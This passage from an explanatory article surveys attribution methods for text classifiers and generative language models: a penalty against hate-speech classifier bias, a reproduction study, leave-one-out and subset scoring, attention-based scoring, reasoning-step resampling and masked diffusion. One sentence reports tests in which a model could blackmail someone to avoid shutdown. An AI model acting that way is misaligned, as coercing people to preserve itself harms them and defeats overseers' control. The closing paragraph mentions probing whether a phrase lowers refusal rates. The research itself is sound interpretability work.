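|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 69.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 ± 3.1 | 77.8 ± 4.8 |
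| Word removal | 67.6 | 60.1 | 63.4 ± 3.1 | 89.8 ± 3.8 |
| Plain occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 60.6 | 69.7 | 64.1 ± 3.2 | 89.4 ± 4.3 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 70.2 | 69.0 | 69.5 ± 1.3 | 83.2 ± 5.0 |
| SOC penalty, α = 1.0 | 64.3 | 69.4 | 66.7 ± 2.5 | 90.1 ± 2.6 |

At α = 1.0, the SOC penalty cut false alarms on news articles from 22% to 10%. F1 also fell, from 67.9 to 66.7, but this drop is about the size of its standard error and may be due to chance. At α = 0.1, F1 was 1.6 points above ordinary BERT's, or about 1.5 standard errors, and false alarms fell only to 17%. Kennedy and colleagues claim that performance on the original kind of data stayed the same or in some cases improved, but the evidence for an improvement is weak.

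Removing group words gave nearly the same accuracy on news articles as the stronger SOC penalty, but the classifier found fewer of the hateful posts (60% recall, against 69% with the penalty). This supports the idea that group words carry useful information in combination with other words.

The comparison with plain occlusion is less clear. At the same weight of 0.1, training with the SOC penalty gave a much higher F1 but lower accuracy on news articles, so the plain penalty seems to act more strongly. SOC at α = 1.0 is a fairer comparison because news accuracy is almost equal, and there SOC's F1 is 2.5 points higher, about two standard errors. Kennedy and colleagues tried only one weight for plain occlusion, and a smaller one might have removed the difference in F1.

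The classifier trained with plain occlusion had the highest recall in the table, 69.7%, but lost precision. The high recall also doesn't fit the explanation that plain occlusion stops the classifier from using combinations, which should make it miss more hateful posts. Perhaps it made up for the lost combinations by reacting to weaker signs of hate, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Kennedy and colleagues repeated the study with posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, using ten group words. Ordinary BERT already had an accuracy of 92.3% on news articles, and each penalty raised it to 95.4% (α = 1.0 for SOC). F1 was 55.4 for ordinary BERT, 53.8 with plain occlusion and 55.0 with SOC.

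They also tested each classifier on the other site's posts. Classifiers trained on Gab did slightly worse on Stormfront with any of the penalties, while those trained on Stormfront did slightly better on Gab. Fewer false alarms on news articles therefore don't guarantee better performance on every new source. Two later papers, *Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection* (2022) and *Domain Classification-based Source-specific Term Penalization for Domain Adaptation in Hate-speech Detection* (2022), address transfer between datasets.

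### What the penalty changed, and what it cost

After training with the SOC penalty, "Muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of words by average SOC score. "Mosques" fell 260 places and "Muhammad" fell 635, although neither was among the 25 penalised words. The penalty seems to have affected related words too, which makes it less likely that the classifier just switched from relying on "Muslim" to relying on "mosques".

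Some words that rose into the top 20, such as "poisoned" and "rotting", are plausible signs of dehumanising language. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that the classifier had learned from the context of the group words. But "stayed", which rose 5,606 places, and "ought" also entered the top 20. Neither has an obvious connection with hate, so the classifier may have replaced some false cues with others.

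On Gab, one epoch (a full pass through the training posts) took about 5 minutes for ordinary BERT, 13 with the plain occlusion penalty and 20 with the SOC penalty. Training took about three epochs, so it took roughly an hour with the SOC penalty. Five samples require ten classifier runs per group word, but posts without group words need no extra runs, which probably explains why the time only quadrupled. Kennedy and colleagues contrast this with an earlier gradient-based penalty that reportedly took 30 times as long as normal training, even for a small network.

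### An attempt to reproduce the results

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran the experiments with code based on the original and added a set of tweets. The table compares their means with the original ones.

| Training data and method | F1, original | F1, rerun | News accuracy, original | News accuracy, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab, ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 60.1 | 77.8 | 70.5 |
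| Gab, word removal | 63.4 | 57.8 | 89.8 | 84.4 |
| Gab, plain occlusion, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 56.5 | 89.4 | 90.2 |
| Gab, SOC, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 64.2 | 83.2 | 74.6 |
| Stormfront, ordinary BERT | 55.4 | 56.5 | 92.3 | 91.9 |
| Stormfront, plain occlusion, α = 0.1 | 53.8 | 55.2 | 95.4 | 92.6 |
| Stormfront, SOC, α = 1.0 | 55.0 | 56.9 | 95.4 | 90.9 |

Nearly all the Gab scores were lower in the rerun, including those for ordinary BERT, so the cause is probably the training setup rather than SOC. SOC still had the highest F1, and its 4-point gain in news accuracy over ordinary BERT was close to the original 5 points.

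On Stormfront, the gain in news accuracy disappeared. The SOC classifier was one point less accurate on news articles than ordinary BERT.

The report's conclusions don't always match its figures. Purohit and colleagues say they could not reproduce SOC's recall advantage over word removal on Gab, but their recall was 66.2% for SOC and 56.0% for word removal, a slightly larger gap than in the original study. They also count the Stormfront improvements as reproduced, even though news accuracy was lower.

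On the tweets, training with plain occlusion gave an F1 of 69.1 and training with SOC gave 66.4, both far above ordinary BERT's 51.6. The plain penalty had a weight of 0.1 and the SOC penalty a weight of 1.0, so the difference between their results can't be attributed to the scores alone. The table may also contain errors. It lists an F1 of 49.4 for word removal, below both the precision (50.7) and the recall (54.7), although F1 always lies between the two in a single run. Purohit and colleagues also say they lacked the time to run SOC repeatedly.

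The rerun therefore supports a benefit from SOC on Gab, but it leaves open whether sampling is worth the extra time on other data.

### Does the effect survive further training?

Many developers start from a classifier that someone else has trained. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) tested whether a penalty applied in the first round of training still reduces bias after a second round without it. They used the plain occlusion penalty, although Jin and others on the team had worked on the SOC version.

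They trained RoBERTa on Stormfront with the penalty, replaced its output layer, and fine-tuned the network on Gab without the penalty. They measured bias on 77,000 sentences built from templates. The measure is the sum, over all group words, of the gap between the false alarm rate for sentences with that word and the overall rate, so a lower score means less bias.

| Training for the Gab classifier | F1 | Bias measure | News accuracy |
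|---|---|---|---|
| Gab only, no penalty | 49.6 | 20.0 | 72.1 |
| Gab only, with penalty | 43.4 | 4.2 | 81.2 |
| Stormfront without penalty, then Gab | 47.8 | 14.0 | 66.7 |
| Stormfront with penalty, then Gab | 49.9 | 12.2 | 75.3 |

The direct penalty reduced bias most but lowered F1 by six points. The transferred penalty left F1 unchanged, but much of the fall in the bias measure came from training on Stormfront first, which lowered it to 14.0 without any penalty. The further fall to 12.2 is small next to the standard deviation of 3.3 between runs. The higher news accuracy is better evidence that some of the penalty's effect transferred.

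Jin, Barbieri and colleagues suggest that this is because the group words had low occlusion scores after the penalised training, and the gradients of those scores were small too. The second round of training was therefore less likely to raise the scores again.

The method was less reliable when one network had to reduce several biases at once. Training the network on Stormfront and on tweets, to reduce bias against both group words and African American English, resulted in a Gab classifier with a news accuracy of 68.4%, below the 72.1% for training on Gab alone without a penalty. The occlusion penalty was also ineffective for gender bias.

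### Does the penalty remove the bias or hide it?

A word can score near zero even if the classifier doesn't treat it neutrally, because opposite effects in different contexts can cancel in the average. This happens with "interesting" when half its contexts contain a negator. The classifier could still flag many harmless posts because of such a word.

Training can also lower the occlusion score without removing the bias, by raising the classifier's score for the text with padding in place of "Muslims" instead of lowering its score for the original text. Real posts don't have padding tokens in the middle, so this wouldn't change the classifier's predictions on them, and the false alarms would remain.

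The news articles are a useful check because accuracy on them is measured without SOC scores or padding. The Gab-trained classifiers' false alarm rate on these articles fell from 22% to 10%, so the penalty changed their predictions as well as the scores. The classifiers still have a 10% false alarm rate, however low the group words' scores are.

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) examined this question on a larger scale. They used plain occlusion and other methods, but not SOC, on online comments that mention race, gender or religion. To measure the bias in a prediction, they replaced the words for one group with words for another and recorded how much the predicted probability changed.

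For a BERT classifier on comments about race, the size of the group words' occlusion scores correlated with this measure at 0.66. Wang and colleagues then trained classifiers with penalties based on several explanation methods. The penalties reduced bias on many measures, and most consistently reduced the differences between groups in the share of toxic comments the classifier missed.

They also tested whether explanations could still reveal the remaining bias. Occlusion scores predicted biased decisions about as well as before. Attention-based explanations, which use the weights a Transformer gives to each token, became much less informative, especially when the penalty had also used attention. A developer who penalises one kind of score should therefore check the result with another kind, or test the predictions directly.

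The results changed little when the list of group words was incomplete. Wang and colleagues repeated the gender experiments using only a few pronouns, such as "he" and "her", as the group words, and measured bias with 222 words for each gender.

However, low scores were a poor way to choose among different classifiers. Swapping the group words in 200 to 500 validation comments and measuring the change directly ranked the classifiers by fairness more reliably than any explanation method did. This test also usually takes less computation than generating the explanations.

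## How is the dependence handled in large generative models?

A classifier scores every text for the same few classes, but a generative model writes its own output. Researchers therefore usually keep the text that the model wrote and measure how probable the model finds it. For a prompt X and a response Y with tokens y₁ to y_L, the score is

s(X) = log P(Y | X) = Σ_t log P(y_t | X, y₁ … y_(t−1)).

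The occlusion score of a part c of the prompt is then

log P(Y | X) − log P(Y | X∖c).

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives this formula for passages in a prompt, where researchers call it leave-one-out. The removed part can also be a single word or a step in the reasoning that some models write before they answer. The context is everything else in the input, which may be thousands of words long.

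Suppose a user asks a model when the Cassini space probe launched and supplies a document that states the date. The model gives the answer "1997" a probability of 90% with the document and 1% without it. The document's score is log(0.90/0.01) = 4.5.

The earlier words of the response also belong to the context. If the response mentions 1997 twice, the second mention stays probable when the document is removed, because the model can copy the first. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, score each sentence of a response separately and count everything before it as input. A document that determined the whole response can therefore score near zero for the last sentence of the response.

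The formula requires the probability of a given response. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that companies that offer models only through an online interface typically don't provide this probability. Most experiments therefore use open models.

### When two documents state the same fact

If the prompt contains two documents that give Cassini's launch date, removing either one leaves the probability at 90%. Each document therefore scores zero, although removing both would lower the log-probability by 4.5. The words "superb" and "brilliant" caused the same problem in a film review. The problem is probably more common in long prompts, because search systems often retrieve several pages on one topic.

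*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) found that redundancy also affects tests of attribution methods. One benchmark masks each element of a page in turn, picks the element whose removal makes the answer least probable, and discards ambiguous cases. Of 145 questions about single pages, 30 concerned a fact that had a second copy. The benchmark kept 37% of those questions and 68% of the others. A benchmark built this way therefore underrepresents the cases in which masking fails.

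A model that learned Cassini's launch date in training may answer correctly without either document, as if it had another copy. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* adapts leave-one-out scores to detect this prior knowledge. It sets negative scores to zero and divides each score by the total. A passage counts as a source if its share is at least 1/k, where k is the number of passages. If no passage has a positive score, the rule attributes the whole answer to prior knowledge. With two identical documents, both scores are zero, so the rule would attribute the answer to prior knowledge even if the model knew nothing about Cassini.

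The methods now in use differ in what they vary and what they keep fixed.

| Method | Averages over | Keeps fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one passage | Nothing | Rest of the prompt, response |
| Removing random subsets | Subsets of this prompt | Response |
| Replacing a token | Likely replacements for the token | Rest of the prompt, response |
| Resampling a reasoning step | New versions of the step and of everything after it | Prompt, earlier reasoning |
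| Sampling and Occlusion (SOC) | New contexts for the phrase | The phrase |

Only SOC replaces the words around the part it measures with other plausible words. The other methods explain one particular prompt, so none of them gives a context-independent score.

### Removing random subsets

Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a common procedure that divides the prompt into sources, such as sentences, and removes each with a probability of one half. It records the probability of the original response given the remaining sources, then repeats this with other random subsets. It then fits a linear function that predicts the probability from the sources that were present, and uses each source's coefficient as its score. ContextCite, an earlier method by Cohen-Wang and others, works this way.

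With enough subsets, an ordinary linear fit gives each source its average effect when a random half of the other sources is present. This is the Banzhaf value from the earlier comparison of methods. In half of the subsets, the second Cassini document is missing and the first one adds 4.5. In the rest, it adds nothing, so each document scores 2.25. (In practice, Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit log-odds, which changes the numbers but not the pattern.)

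The score still depends on how many other documents state the fact. If m documents state it and the procedure keeps each source with probability k, each of them scores

4.5 × (1 − k)^(m−1).

| Documents stating the fact | Remove only one | Keep half at random | Keep a tenth at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 4.05 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.28 | 2.95 |

No single proportion of kept sources suits both redundant sources and sources that are needed together. Keeping fewer sources reduces the effect of redundancy, but it also lowers the scores of sources that are needed together. If the answer requires two documents together, each scores 4.5 × k, where k is the proportion of sources kept. Each document therefore scores 2.25 when the procedure keeps half of the sources and 0.45 when it keeps a tenth.

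The procedure also needs many runs of the model, from 32 to 256 per response in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' experiments. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies the related problem of how few runs are enough to approximate the leave-one-out scores of all passages at once.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose a faster method, AT2, which learns to predict the effects of removal from the model's attention weights. A Transformer has many attention heads, each of which decides how much every token draws on the tokens before it. AT2 gives each head h a fixed weight θ_h and computes

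score of source c = Σ_h θ_h × (attention from the response to c in head h).

The weights matter because some heads are more informative than others. In one example, the model had to find a player's shortest field goal in a football report. One head attended to the distances of his three field goals, while others attended to apparently unrelated words.

To learn the weights, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran the model 32 times on each of 2,000 training examples, removing a random subset of tokens each time, for a total of about 64,000 runs. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of a single run. After about 2,000 responses, this method has used less computation in total, including training, than running the model 32 times for every response.

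AT2 performed about as well as fitting a separate linear function with many runs. The tests used two general models, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and a smaller model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Averaging the attention of all heads worked poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. The tests measured how well scores predict the effect of removing parts of the same prompt, so they don't show whether a score would apply to another prompt.

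A more practical test used questions whose answers require two passages from a larger set. Keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores improved the model's answers. This suggests that the scores identify useful passages, regardless of how well they predict the effect of removing a passage.

AT2 uses the same head weights for every prompt, but the attention depends on the prompt. If two documents state the same fact, the heads may attend to both or mainly to one, and the scores will be split or concentrated accordingly. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* tests for this kind of difference by adding near-copies of retrieved passages to prompts and checking whether a method splits the credit among the copies or concentrates it on one. Splitting credits the documents more fairly, but concentrating makes it easier to see that the fact mattered.

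### Reporting the redundancy itself

A method can estimate the interaction between the two documents instead of dividing the effect between them. Each document adds 4.5 on its own, and their interaction is −4.5. These three numbers show that either document is enough.

The exact calculation uses every subset of the input. Qin and colleagues could calculate it because their features were the few words of a multiple-choice question. Their example about animals that don't lay eggs has 13 words, including the answer options, and therefore 8,192 subsets, while a prompt with 50 documents has about 10¹⁵ subsets of documents.

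Kang and colleagues reduce the number of runs by assuming that only a few interactions matter. A later method, *ProxySPEX* (2025), trains a set of small decision trees to predict the model's outputs on masked prompts, then calculates the interactions from the trees. In one test with 8n log₂ n masked prompts for n features (about 2,260 for 50 documents), it identified more influential features than a linear fit without interactions. With the same number of masked prompts, Kang and colleagues' method beat the linear fit only on sentiment analysis.

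Redundancy among many sources makes the list of interactions long. If five documents state the same fact, all 31 combinations of them have a non-zero term, whose sign alternates with the number of documents in the combination. Qin and colleagues therefore also use OR interactions, which take effect when at least one of their members is present. A single OR interaction of 4.5 describes the combined effect of all five documents.

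These interactions still describe only one prompt, and Qin and colleagues found that trivial changes to the surrounding template can make most of the strong ones unstable. However, adding a second copy of a document leaves its own effect at 4.5, while its leave-one-out score falls to zero.

### Replacing prompt tokens with likely alternatives

Input marginalization replaces a word with likely alternatives from a masked language model. A generative model that writes from left to right can supply its own alternatives, although it predicts each token only from those before it. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use Bayes' rule to take the later tokens into account:

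P(w | rest) ∝ P(w | before) × P(after | before, w).

Here w is a possible replacement, and "before" and "after" are the parts of the prompt on either side of it. The rule favours tokens that fit the earlier text and also make the later text probable. The token's score is

A = log P(Y | X) − log Σ_w P(w | rest) × P(Y | X with w),

where w runs over the whole vocabulary, including the original token.

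This formula has the same weakness as OLM for predictable words. If the model gives the original token a probability π, the sum is at least π × P(Y | X), and therefore

A ≤ −log π.

Token replacement makes the problem of redundancy worse. Suppose "1997" is one token and appears in both Cassini documents. When the method hides it in the first document, the model may restore it with 98% probability because the second document contains the same date. The score then can't exceed 0.02. Even without this limit, the score would be low, because the model could still get the answer from the second document after a different year replaced "1997" in the first.

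A score can also be strongly negative, which means that other tokens would make the response more probable. Shilpika and colleagues gave a small Llama model a prompt with the heading "Passage" and a question about Cassini. The response was confused, and part of the word "Passage" had a negative score. When they changed the word to "Sentence", based on the preferred alternatives, the model gave a more coherent answer beginning "The answer is 1997."

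Shilpika and colleagues also measure how predictable each prompt token is, using the entropy of P(w | rest). Entropy is low when one replacement is much more probable than the others. Most tokens with scores near zero were predictable, except in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. They interpret unpredictable tokens with scores near zero as signs of insufficient training. But such tokens can also be ordinary details that don't affect the response. For example, in a prompt about a police officer who examines a doorknob, the officer could just as well be a customs officer.

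In comparisons with five other methods, including occlusion and LIME, the new score was usually better or close to the best. The evidence is limited because the comparisons used only seven short prompts and six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. The deletion test also replaces the highest-scoring tokens instead of removing them, which may favour a method based on replacement, as Pham and colleagues found for input marginalization.

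Trying every token in the vocabulary at each position is slow. With 50,000 possible tokens, a 40-token prompt requires two million model runs. Shilpika and colleagues suggest using only the most probable replacements in future work.

ReAGent (Zhao and Shan, 2024), one of the methods in the comparison, also replaces tokens with plausible alternatives. It repeatedly replaces a share of the tokens and combines the resulting drops in the probability of the output. Replacing several tokens at once can remove redundant tokens together, so ReAGent can detect some effects that single replacements miss. But it measures each drop from the original prompt, and the user has to choose the share of tokens and the number of repetitions.

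### Resampling a reasoning step

A reasoning model may write dozens of sentences before it answers. Deleting one sentence and keeping the rest often has little effect, because later sentences repeat or build on it. *Thought Anchors* (2025) instead resamples that sentence and everything after it, then compares the final answers. This removes later repetitions of the information unless the model generates them again.

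The new sentence may say the same thing as the old one. Suppose the sentence "So the launch was in 1997" leads to the answer "1997" in 90% of continuations. When the model rewrites it, 80% of the new sentences have the same meaning and also lead to that answer 90% of the time. The other 20% differ, and lead to it 40% of the time. The average is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%,

so rewriting the sentence lowers the share by only 10 percentage points. To deal with this, *Thought Anchors* also computes a counterfactual importance, which uses only sentences with a different meaning. In the example, it is 90% − 40% = 50 points. (The paper warns that the unfiltered measure may overestimate sentences that the model tends to repeat, but in this example it underestimates them.)

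Pham and colleagues rejected a similar repair for single words because the remaining alternatives to a predictable word are implausible. The repair works better for reasoning steps, since every alternative is a sentence the model generated in that position. It requires more attempts when alternatives are rare. Collecting 30 different sentences takes about 150 attempts if 20% differ, and 3,000 if 1% do.

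Filtering the rewritten sentence doesn't stop the model from returning to the same idea later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a sentence's resilience, the number of resamples needed to eliminate its content. The sentence's effect is the change in the output when that content is completely absent. In tests where a model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether it did so. Someone reading a single transcript might easily have thought those sentences were the reason for the blackmail.

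Macar and colleagues also compared resampling with inserting sentences the model hadn't written. In decision-making tasks, the inserted sentences had small and unstable effects, which is another reason to draw alternatives from the model.

Resampling averages only over what the model might write next, while SOC averages over the text on both sides of a phrase. Because resampling keeps the prompt and earlier reasoning fixed, a step's importance still applies only to that problem at that point in the reasoning.

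### Does masked diffusion provide a neutral blank?

A masked diffusion model learns to restore text in which a random share of the tokens is hidden. To write a response, it starts with a row of [MASK] tokens and fills them in over several steps. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (August 2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues argue that such a model learns to treat [MASK] as "no information at this position". For ordinary generative models, they say, padding or a vector of zeros is an out-of-distribution input. *DeltaTrace* (2026), for example, uses the end-of-text token as the blank for reasoning models, although that token has its own meaning.

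Madsen and colleagues' model, Steerling-8B, works on blocks of 64 tokens. During the main stage of training, it draws a separate masking rate between 0 and 1 for each block, so every number of hidden tokens from 0 to 64 is equally likely. When they later trained it to follow instructions, they continued to mask the user's prompt as well as the response, so that masked prompts would stay familiar to the model.

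This is good evidence that single masked words are in distribution. That is less certain for longer gaps, because training hides tokens independently and so rarely hides ten adjacent tokens in an otherwise complete block.

Madsen and colleagues define a token's importance as the change in the output's logit when [MASK] replaces it, which is plain occlusion with a better placeholder. In practice, they use Integrated Gradients, which moves the token's vector gradually from [MASK] to the original word and adds up the gradients. Only the two ends of this path occur in training, not the whole path as they argue, because a vector halfway between [MASK] and "France" doesn't correspond to any token. Replacing the token directly would avoid this problem but require one extra run per token.

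Even a [MASK] token seen in training may not be neutral. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) added 50 mask tokens to the input of several diffusion models. Gradients suggested that the prediction was more sensitive to these masks than to the real words, though one family of models, Dream, showed no matching effect on performance. The extra masks came at the end, where the model normally generates text, so masks inside a prompt may be less disruptive.

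A well-trained [MASK] also doesn't mean that the word is absent. It means that the model has to infer the word. If the model's predictions are accurate and consistent, then

P(Y | X with [MASK]) = Σ_w P(w | rest) × P(Y | X with w).

Shilpika and colleagues calculate this sum over the whole vocabulary, and a diffusion model could approximate it in one run. But the result has the same upper limit of −log π. In "The capital of France is Paris, and the largest city in France is", masking one "France" would change little, because the word is predictable from the rest of the sentence.

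By the same reasoning, masking the context can give a different score from sampling it. Suppose a diffusion model reads a film review and predicts whether its rating is positive. Half of all reviews are positive, but 70% of those that mention popcorn are. When the full review is visible, "popcorn" doesn't affect the model's prediction. When only "popcorn" is visible, the model should predict a positive rating with a probability of 70%. With "popcorn" masked too, it should predict 50%. Masking the context therefore gives the word a score of log(0.70/0.50) = 0.34, whereas SOC gives it zero, because removing it from a complete review doesn't change the prediction.

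Such a model can therefore take masked contexts as input, but the resulting scores show what a word suggests about the missing text. The older measure for DNA sequences would similarly have credited "popcorn" for its neighbours. Measuring how the model uses the word in full reviews would still require sampling the context. A diffusion model could do the sampling itself, since it can fill gaps using the text on both sides, and [MASK] could then replace the phrase.

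A diffusion language model doesn't have to write from left to right, so there is a further choice about which text to explain. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) distinguishes explaining the final output from explaining one of the partly masked texts produced during generation. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) computes scores at each step. It uses a fully masked prompt as the baseline, and the tokens' scores add up to the effect of inserting the whole prompt. Each token's score still depends on the other tokens in the prompt.

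### Could SOC be applied to a generative model?

Recent work on attribution for generative models doesn't appear to apply SOC directly. One obstacle is SOC's window, since replacing ten words on each side of the Cassini date would leave the second document unchanged. The sampler would have to replace whole documents, and a good sampler might generate the same date again.

The other obstacle is that the response may not fit the sampled prompts. Unlike "positive", which is a possible label for any film review, "1997" answers only certain questions. If a sampled prompt were about cooking, that answer would be extremely improbable with or without the document, and we would learn little about how the model uses the document by comparing the two probabilities.

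SOC is better suited to outputs that make sense for many prompts. For example, a developer might want to know whether the phrase "for a school project" makes a model less likely to refuse a request. The score could be the log-odds of a refusal, and the contexts could be different requests containing the phrase. If the model refuses in its first few words, 20 contexts would take 40 short runs. A developer with enough real requests could use those instead of sampled ones, like the corpus average that worked well for common words in Yelp reviews.
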